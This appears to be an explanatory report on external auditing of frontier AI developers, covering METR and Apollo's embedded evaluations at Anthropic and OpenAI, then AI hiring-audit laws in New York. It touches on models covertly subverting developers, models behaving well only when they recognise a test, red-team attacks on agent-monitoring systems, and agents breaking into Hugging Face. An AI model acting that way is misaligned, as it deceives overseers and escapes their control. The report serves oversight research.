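The companies did have another form of control. Until a company approved the release of its private information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone, even after reading an unflattering private report. If the company with the worst monitoring had done so, the published findings would have made the industry look better than it was, and readers would not have known.

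METR offered this option to get companies to take part, and it may well have been necessary for a first attempt. Publishing the number of companies that started would help, although there are so few frontier developers that people could probably guess which ones had left. A safer rule might be to let companies leave freely until METR sends the private reports, and to announce any later departure.

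The terms for the risk report reviews had the opposite weakness. Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of Opus 4.6 and automated research, but it could not keep secret that METR was doing them. The four-company project gave no company a veto over its report, but let any of them withdraw without readers knowing. Silent withdrawal seems worse for readers, because a vetoed review leaves a visible gap that at least prompts people to ask what happened.

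METR was unusually open about how its need for good relationships had affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question.

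Each of these choices is defensible, since many careful writers would cut a shaky claim about anyone. But every choice favoured the companies, and readers can't see their combined effect. Avoiding comparisons also weakens one of the main pressures on a company to improve, the embarrassment of looking worse than its rivals. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose next time.

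METR also argues that assessing a whole company is a more promising way to track misalignment than reviewing reports about particular models, because it can repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not the company is releasing anything. It tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. But these assessments still rely on the companies for many of their facts, so a company that lied could mislead METR.

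### Compliance reviews and tests by a rival

A compliance review is narrower and checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, the document where it promises to take certain precautions as its models become more capable. Homewood and colleagues proposed such reviews in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They expect the reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but also to cost money, create security risks and possibly damage the company's reputation. They describe options ranging from minimalist to comprehensive but don't test them.

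This question is easier to answer than whether a model is safe. If a framework requires a company to finish certain tests before staff can use a new model, a reviewer can compare the date of the tests with the date staff got access. In the pilot, METR asked whether anyone had reported sabotage-related violations of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic said it had received no such reports. A compliance reviewer would also check the records.

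The weakness of a compliance review is that the company writes the rules. Anthropic's August risk report lists changes to its framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to update a threshold, but it could also stay in compliance by loosening a rule it was about to break. A compliance reviewer should therefore say when the company last changed each rule and whether it would have passed under the old one. A compliance review can catch a company that ignores a good framework, and it fits fairly well with a review of the risk report, which can find problems with the framework even when the company follows it.

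Anthropic and OpenAI tried a different approach in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some of the models' safeguards for the tests, and both published their results that August. The testers were skilled and had no reason to be lenient, so the exchange avoided the usual problem of insiders judging their own work.

The two companies' tests of each other's models had other problems. A developer tends to fix the faults that its own tests reveal, so its models may do better on those tests than a rival's equally safe models. As rivals, the companies had a commercial reason to find fault, but each knew that the other would be publishing results about its models, which might have encouraged both to be polite. With only two companies and one round, it is hard to say which pressure was stronger.

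Compared with METR's reviews, the exchange produced new evidence about how models behave, but neither company had to open its records. For instance, OpenAI could give Claude a difficult test, but the test would not have revealed Anthropic's mistake about the pressure its training had put on the model's reasoning.

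## Evaluators placed inside the company

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depended mainly on what Anthropic had written down and chosen to share. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, and can search internal data and question the people who produced it. The idea became prominent with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

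Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down, so Amodei also proposed placing evaluators inside frontier AI companies. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, proprietary or legally privileged information, but couldn't redact a finding just for being unfavourable. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent.

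The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents strengthened the case for embedding evaluators in the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final model could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

### Bank examiners as a precedent

For decades, US regulators have kept teams of examiners at the largest banks, where they read internal risk reports and question managers. These examiners have legal powers that AI evaluators lack. A bank can't send its examiners away or lawfully refuse to show them its records.

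Examiners were working at the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but many failed to challenge the risks those banks were taking. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to lead a review of its own supervision. The 2009 review found that supervisors were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to contradict their colleagues. One supervisor recalled seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

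The review also blamed mistaken beliefs, including faith that markets would correct themselves. An examiner who shares a bank's assumptions may go easy on it without feeling any loyalty.

Knowing about the problem may not have been enough to fix it. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published recordings secretly made by Carmen Segarra, an examiner the New York Fed had assigned to Goldman Sachs and later dismissed. In them, some of her colleagues seemed hesitant to confront the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations about its supervision.

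The law keeps most bank examiners' findings confidential, so the public can't see when an examiner has been too lenient. Embedded AI evaluators may avoid this problem because they can usually publish something, though they have much less power over the company. Whether publication makes up for the missing legal powers depends on the terms of each agreement.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

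On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

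On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire, which builds tools for examining what happens inside a model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
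| Duration | Permanent, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, and one training run for METR's first assessment |
| Who sets the questions | METR controlled its methods and conclusions in its autumn assessment | Apollo tests four set claims, and METR sets priorities within the chosen run |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive material, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential material from Apollo's reports, with the same exception |
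| Staff interviews | About 15 in METR's autumn assessment | Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation or independent proof to publish what it learns from staff |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo will publish two reports, and Goodfire will publish lessons as it goes |

The two companies' redaction terms look similar, but small differences in wording could matter. OpenAI may "request" that Apollo remove evidence behind its conclusions, but the wording doesn't make clear whether Apollo could refuse. Apollo can at least explain how any redaction affects its conclusions and what readers can judge for themselves.

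### OpenAI's pledge and what it offered

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI offered its evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, monitoring systems, training data and checkpoints. For the first stage of its work, Apollo gets selected models and checkpoints, along with the data relevant to its questions.

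Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He also reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers find the terms unacceptable. OpenAI doesn't mention the pledge and describes the terms as a first phase and as part of its commitments under the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

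METR's first assessment at OpenAI is narrow but hard for the company to rig. It covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This gives OpenAI less room to steer the assessment than if it had picked a small run with little misbehaviour. METR can sample checkpoints and records from the run and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. An employee who found something odd could ask whether it had also happened in other runs, but METR's agreed access covers only this one.

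The rule on staff interviews is more worrying. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish the claim if it finds logs that confirm it. If no logs exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the engineer said.

A rule like this makes sense because employees can be mistaken and a published mistake could be hard to correct. But asking OpenAI for an attestation may also reveal what its employee disclosed, and perhaps which employee. Staff could reasonably worry about that after the dispute over how Korbak communicated with METR. Apollo could protect its sources by asking OpenAI to attest to a long list of facts, most of which Apollo had learned elsewhere.

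Goodfire's work seems closer to a second-party audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. *The Information*, cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but the possibility of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

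### The four claims Apollo will test

Apollo will put a team of six inside OpenAI to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, which it calls "subversion". According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, the team will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Models do not attempt subversion even in demanding tests and red teaming.
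3. No model has tried to subvert its developers while working inside OpenAI.
4. People could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

One report will cover training incentives, and the other will cover the remaining three claims. Both will include the questions that Apollo couldn't assess.

Apollo Research had proposed a similar list in October and said developers could continue safely only if they could confidently make all four claims. Its wording was stricter in two places. It said that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while the pilot's question is whether it would be detectable. The difference matters because a company could keep records that would reveal a plot to any careful reader, but have nobody reading them. Apollo also asked for evidence that a model has no propensity for subversion, which good behaviour in tests may not provide, since a model that recognises tests could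 have the propensity and still behave well in all of them.

These differences may only come from summarising the claims briefly. Apollo's reports should state which version of each claim it tested, since a company could pass a test of the weaker version and then advertise the stronger one.

Inside access helps with each claim in a different way. To check training incentives, Apollo needs to know which behaviour earned rewards, which it can't reliably infer from the finished model. To check the claim about internal use, Apollo needs to know where OpenAI used its models and which of those uses OpenAI recorded. Even complete records could only show that attempts were rare, for the same reason that a clean sample of agent logs can't show there were no unauthorised actions. To test detection, Apollo could plant examples of subversive reasoning and count how many the monitors flag.

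### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's largest published result from this kind of access concerns how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It began before Amodei's essay, so its terms may not match those Anthropic later announced. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader category than those Amodei described.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed staff about 15 times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and how employees used AI.

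*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team also saw scores for unreleased models and learned when each became available to most employees. Those dates are useful because a public launch can come long after a model starts helping with research, and some models never launch. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore had much deeper access to company records than usual, but less access to the models than an ordinary pre-release test provides.

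METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed with this estimate. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier rate |
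|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not decisions such as which models to include or what to assume about how task difficulty varies. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally well. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

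METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. By that guess, if Anthropic's progress has doubled, AI has added 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. If progress is really only 1.3 times as fast as before, AI has added just 0.24 times the old rate. The two cases have very different policy implications, and METR's evidence doesn't exclude either.

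Interviews gave some evidence about what caused the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but could now try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

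In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same training run to finish, so the company as a whole may have sped up much less. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

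### What readers can check

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of the bottlenecks that might slow research. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

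Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be very useful to a rival. Publishing one would also be awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. But the redactions also prevent outside experts from judging whether a bottleneck will soon stop the acceleration, which is one of the most important questions about it.

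Outside readers can still check some of the argument, though they can't rerun the full analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that scores from public models alone could be explained by a single jump in ability with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Adding scores from internal models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders would probably not have known this without METR's work.

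METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

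The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader would probably have imagined a figure like 1.5, or at least assumed Anthropic was confident it was below two. An ordinary reviewer could notice the problem only if the company shared both versions, and METR would have struggled to assess the 1.97 estimate without the underlying data.

### Low risk and a crossed threshold

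METR published its review of the August risk report's section on automated research on the same day as its own assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These findings are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold below the point where it expects serious danger. Crossing the threshold should prompt the company to strengthen its precautions in time. The disagreement is mostly about when Anthropic should have started treating the problem as more urgent.

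Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues did the investigation, wrote that, based on their report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted by Mowshowitz). The word "dramatic" is open to argument, and a company that writes a vague threshold also gets to interpret it first. METR's access reduced uncertainty about the facts but couldn't settle what the policy meant.

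METR's earlier review of automated research had to rely on a badly designed survey of 16 employees. This time the reviewers had much better evidence, because they could compare Anthropic's argument with internal data they had examined themselves. Readers gained less, since they received a better-informed opinion without most of the reasons for it.

Some kinds of inside work avoid this problem. METR lists two three-week exercises in which people tried to defeat a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic (results published in March), and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research did it at OpenAI (results published in October). Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A successful attack on a monitor is easier to verify than an estimate of research speed, because the company can repeat the attack and then check whether a fix works. OpenAI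 says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR hasn't verified this.

### Proposed standards

Three weeks after Amodei's essay, Apollo Research published principles for embedded evaluations of scheming. It wants evaluators to build their assessments around developers' claims and report the results publicly. It says embedding could achieve very little if evaluators lack access, have too few resources, or produce findings that have little influence on decisions about developing AI. Apollo drew many of its principles from auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls them a minimal starting point.

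The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum covers all kinds of AI risk and goes into more detail about the relationship between evaluator and company. It sets five minimum conditions:

- **Independence.** Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
- **Several evaluators.** Companies should use organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and encourage them to explain where they disagree.
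- **Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests.
- **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding they can count on if their findings are unflattering.
- **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

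Neither company's known terms meet all five. OpenAI gives evaluators narrower access than the letter requires, and its attestation rule restricts what they can do with private conversations. All four of its first evaluators focus on alignment and safeguards, so they can check each other's work, but none covers risks such as biological weapons. Anthropic covers a wider range of risks because it brought in SecureBio, but it had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's assessment, which is far broader than the letter would allow.

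The condition on other business could also exclude large consultancies, which often sell many services to the same client. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm can meet those criteria and still do valuable business with the company, so whether Accenture would satisfy the letter depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

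The letter's condition on boards could be very useful, though it has received less attention than the demand for access. An evaluator who finds an urgent problem may not be able to publish it for weeks. Telling the directors at once gives people with power over management a chance to act, without revealing trade secrets outside the company.

### Friendship with the people under audit

An evaluator who works inside the company will probably make friends there. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join Friday drinks come to see employees almost as friends and find it difficult to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In cultural capture, overseers adopt the outlook of the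 people they oversee, even without a bribe or a job offer.

Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. This makes it harder to stay independent, since auditors will get to know the employees who can explain the evidence. But they can interview employees without socialising with them. Evaluators could work in a separate room, interview staff in pairs and have a colleague who never visits the company review their conclusions. An evaluation organisation could also rotate the people it sends while keeping its knowledge of the company, as the evidence on financial auditors suggests.

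Career ties were already an issue in METR's assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure helps, but it would be simpler for companies to agree not to recruit evaluators during an assessment or for some months afterwards.

METR's November reports are weak evidence that evaluators placed inside a company don't quickly lose their independence. After eleven weeks of close contact, METR's staff publicly questioned whether Anthropic had missed a threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. But readers can't see any criticisms that the staff softened or left out. A better test would have a second team review the same evidence without meeting Anthropic's employees, and would then compare the two teams' conclusions.

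### Too few people

Chiodo says an audit team needs expertise that matches the development team's roles one for one, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. By that standard, no current evaluator could audit a whole frontier developer. METR's two and a half people spent about 28 person-weeks at Anthropic, or roughly half a person-year. Apollo's six people will spend at most two person-years at OpenAI.

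The rule seems too strict for an audit of a few specific claims. Apollo doesn't need an expert in every part of OpenAI's business to find out whether training rewarded deception. But a small team will tend to examine the areas it knows best, and a company could describe the result as if the team had examined everything. Apollo's promise to list the questions it couldn't assess should make it harder for a company to overstate the audit's scope.

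More money may not quickly solve the shortage. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which could pay for far more than two and a half people. It is harder to find staff who can understand frontier AI research and don't already work for a developer.

Evaluators can also use AI to review more evidence. METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis, so Claude models probably helped analyse Anthropic's own data. This saves time but weakens the technological independence that Ghanem and Al-Bander grade, because the tool may have the same faults as the models under study. METR could rerun its most important analyses with another developer's model, but Anthropic would have to allow a rival's system to read its confidential data. METR could avoid this by running an open-weight model on secure hardware.

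### Access the company can take back

Embedded evaluators at AI companies depend on voluntary agreements. METR's access at Anthropic exceeded its expectations, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety research and improving its models' capabilities. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't responding to an unfavourable finding.

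The dropped check is still a bad sign, because Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators for much the same purpose. If a company says it is slowing down so that safety work can catch up, outsiders will want to know how it is using its computing power. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the check, but a bank supervisor could have insisted on the data anyway.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Public pledges offer some protection, since reporters would notice if Anthropic removed METR's evaluators after a harsh report. They are less useful against small changes, such as slower replies or a narrower scope next time. Promises can also shrink considerably before the work begins, as OpenAI's did between Altman's pledge and the company's November terms.

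Some critics object to the voluntary design itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position can benefit from looking responsible and from rules that hold back its competitors. Embedded evaluation can still be useful, but these motives are a good reason to set its terms in law. Amodei has since moved some way in this direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them.

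### Relying on the evaluator's judgement

If readers can't see the evidence, they have to decide whether to trust the evaluator. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. That goes too far, because unrestricted publication could expose security weaknesses or help someone build a weapon. But a right to redact any non-public information covers nearly everything an evaluator goes inside the company to find.

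Opaque judgement has drawn sharp criticism from within METR. Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views on difficult questions. In Cotra's view, this would also help companies copy each other's safety methods, which they mostly learn about through public documents, and let scientists outside the industry help set standards. Outsiders could also tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for companies to choose friendly ones.

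Cotra also thinks investigators should spend less time verifying companies' claims and more time producing new evidence. Apollo's approach instead starts with four claims and tests each one, which makes it easier to tell when a company has failed but leaves less room to discover problems that none of the claims cover. An embedded team could reasonably do both, perhaps by reserving part of its time for questions the company didn't agree to in advance.

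METR's November assessment fell well short of the transparency that Cotra wants, but Mowshowitz accepts this as a condition of getting a report at all. He suggests that the US Congress ask to see the full version and, if necessary, subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then check METR's judgement without competitors learning the details, provided legislators could keep them secret and had staff who understood them.

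Anthropic could also let a second organisation read METR's unredacted report and publish whether it agreed, which would fit the AI Evaluator Forum's call for evaluators to share their differences. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A second team working from the same private data would be especially informative because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and METR's own staff didn't all agree on the answer.

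## What happens after an AI audit reports its findings

An accurate audit can still change nothing, because the auditee has to fix its product or stop using it, and it may do so only if the law makes it respond, customers or reporters complain, or a regulator threatens a fine. New York City's law on hiring tools is probably the best-documented test of these pressures on AI. Researchers have counted the published audits and interviewed the auditors, and the state has reviewed the city's enforcement.

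### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

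The law relies on publicity to change employers' behaviour. An employer whose tool selects Black women at half the rate of white men can keep using the tool if it posts the numbers. Supporters expected job seekers to avoid employers with bad results, and employers to demand fairer tools from vendors. But an employer doesn't have to offer another way to apply unless a different law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. Applicants without that right who dislike the audit results can only apply elsewhere.

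The law also covers fewer tools than its name suggests. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and nobody checks that decision in advance.

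In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) blame industry lobbying for the narrow definition. They interviewed 16 auditors and other experts and found that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors struggled to get data because the law binds employers but not the vendors who build the tools and hold much of the information about them. Auditors also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

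The Ada Lovelace Institute says in its summary of the interviews that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing ecosystem that made hiring fairer. The interviews are good evidence that the audits worked badly, but they can't show whether hiring became fairer.

### How many employers posted an audit

In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched employers' websites as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, report what they found after checking the results and writing to the employers:

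| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both documents. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about, for example, warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed to applicants.

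The 95% of employers with no posted audit didn't necessarily break the law. They might not use such a tool, consider their tool exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit along with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

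The published results look too good to be representative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual warning level for discrimination, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Another employer posted an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but removed it before the students began searching.

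Selective publication could easily produce this pattern. Suppose half of all audited tools fall below 0.8, and employers post every good audit but only 5% of the bad ones. For every 100 audits, readers would see 50 good ones and two or three bad ones, so about 5% of the published audits would be bad. These numbers are hypothetical, and measurement errors could also explain some of the good results.

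An employer can have a sound financial reason to withhold an audit with bad results. Posting it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while the penalty for a single violation that lasts all year is at most $547,500, and applies only if the city detects the violation. The city required publication, but neither it nor the federal government protected employers that complied from lawsuits over the results.

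The federal part of this threat may be shrinking. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the Trump administration is attacking legal protection against "disparate impact", where a hiring practice unfairly excludes a group, even unintentionally. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission is close to dropping decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination. Employers may then be less afraid to publish a bad ratio, but they will have less reason to fix the tool.

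### What a posted audit can hide

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit in the collection, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

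Audits often lack information about applicants' race or sex. Suppose an audit covers 500 men, of whom the tool selects 200, and 500 women, of whom it selects 180. The impact ratio for women is 0.9. But the auditor left out another 200 applicants who didn't give their sex. If all 200 were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio would be 0.64. That is the worst case, but readers can't rule it out unless the auditor reports how the tool treated these applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

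Combining data from different jobs can also hide bias. The city's rules even let employers that use the same vendor's tool pool their data. In this invented example, the tool favours men in both jobs:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 160 of 200 (80%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Engineering | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0.67 |
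| Both together | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 1.10 |

Women do better overall only because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would report no problem for women. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role.

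For tools that score applicants, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, the groups could look equal at the median but be very unequally represented among the people interviewed.

Readers may not be able to follow a tool's audits over time because the city keeps no public collection of them. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers and auditors replacing old reports with new ones at the same web address. The researchers had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy.

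### How the city enforced the law

The city agency waited for complaints and received few. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her agency had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. Applicants also have little basis for a complaint if the employer never discloses that it uses a tool.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the right agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one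 caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies in which the agency had found only one problem. They found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and whether the employer had posted the audit properly. One company could have had several, but if most of these violations were real, the agency had missed most of them. It had barely used its own written procedure or the city's technology experts.

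All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The agency therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply, but not those that had published nothing. An employer could have avoided the check by not publishing an audit.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to handle complaints better, consult technical experts and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it refused to look for violations nobody had complained about, to study why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the Comptroller's 17 cases. Wright and colleagues had thought the law didn't allow the agency to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it did, so the agency was largely choosing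 not to.

This may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff and a research division for data-heavy investigations. The law firm expects the agency to target algorithmic decisions, among other things, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Law firms and consultants profit when employers worry about enforcement, so a penalty against an employer that failed to post a required audit would be better evidence of change.

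The law changed some behaviour without penalties. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. A human recruiter may be more biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to compare the two.

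### Companies named in public

The best-known evidence that publicity can improve an AI product comes from facial analysis. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the study named the companies.

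Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after publication, and added two companies that *Gender Shades* hadn't tested. Their paper, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | Named in the first study | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
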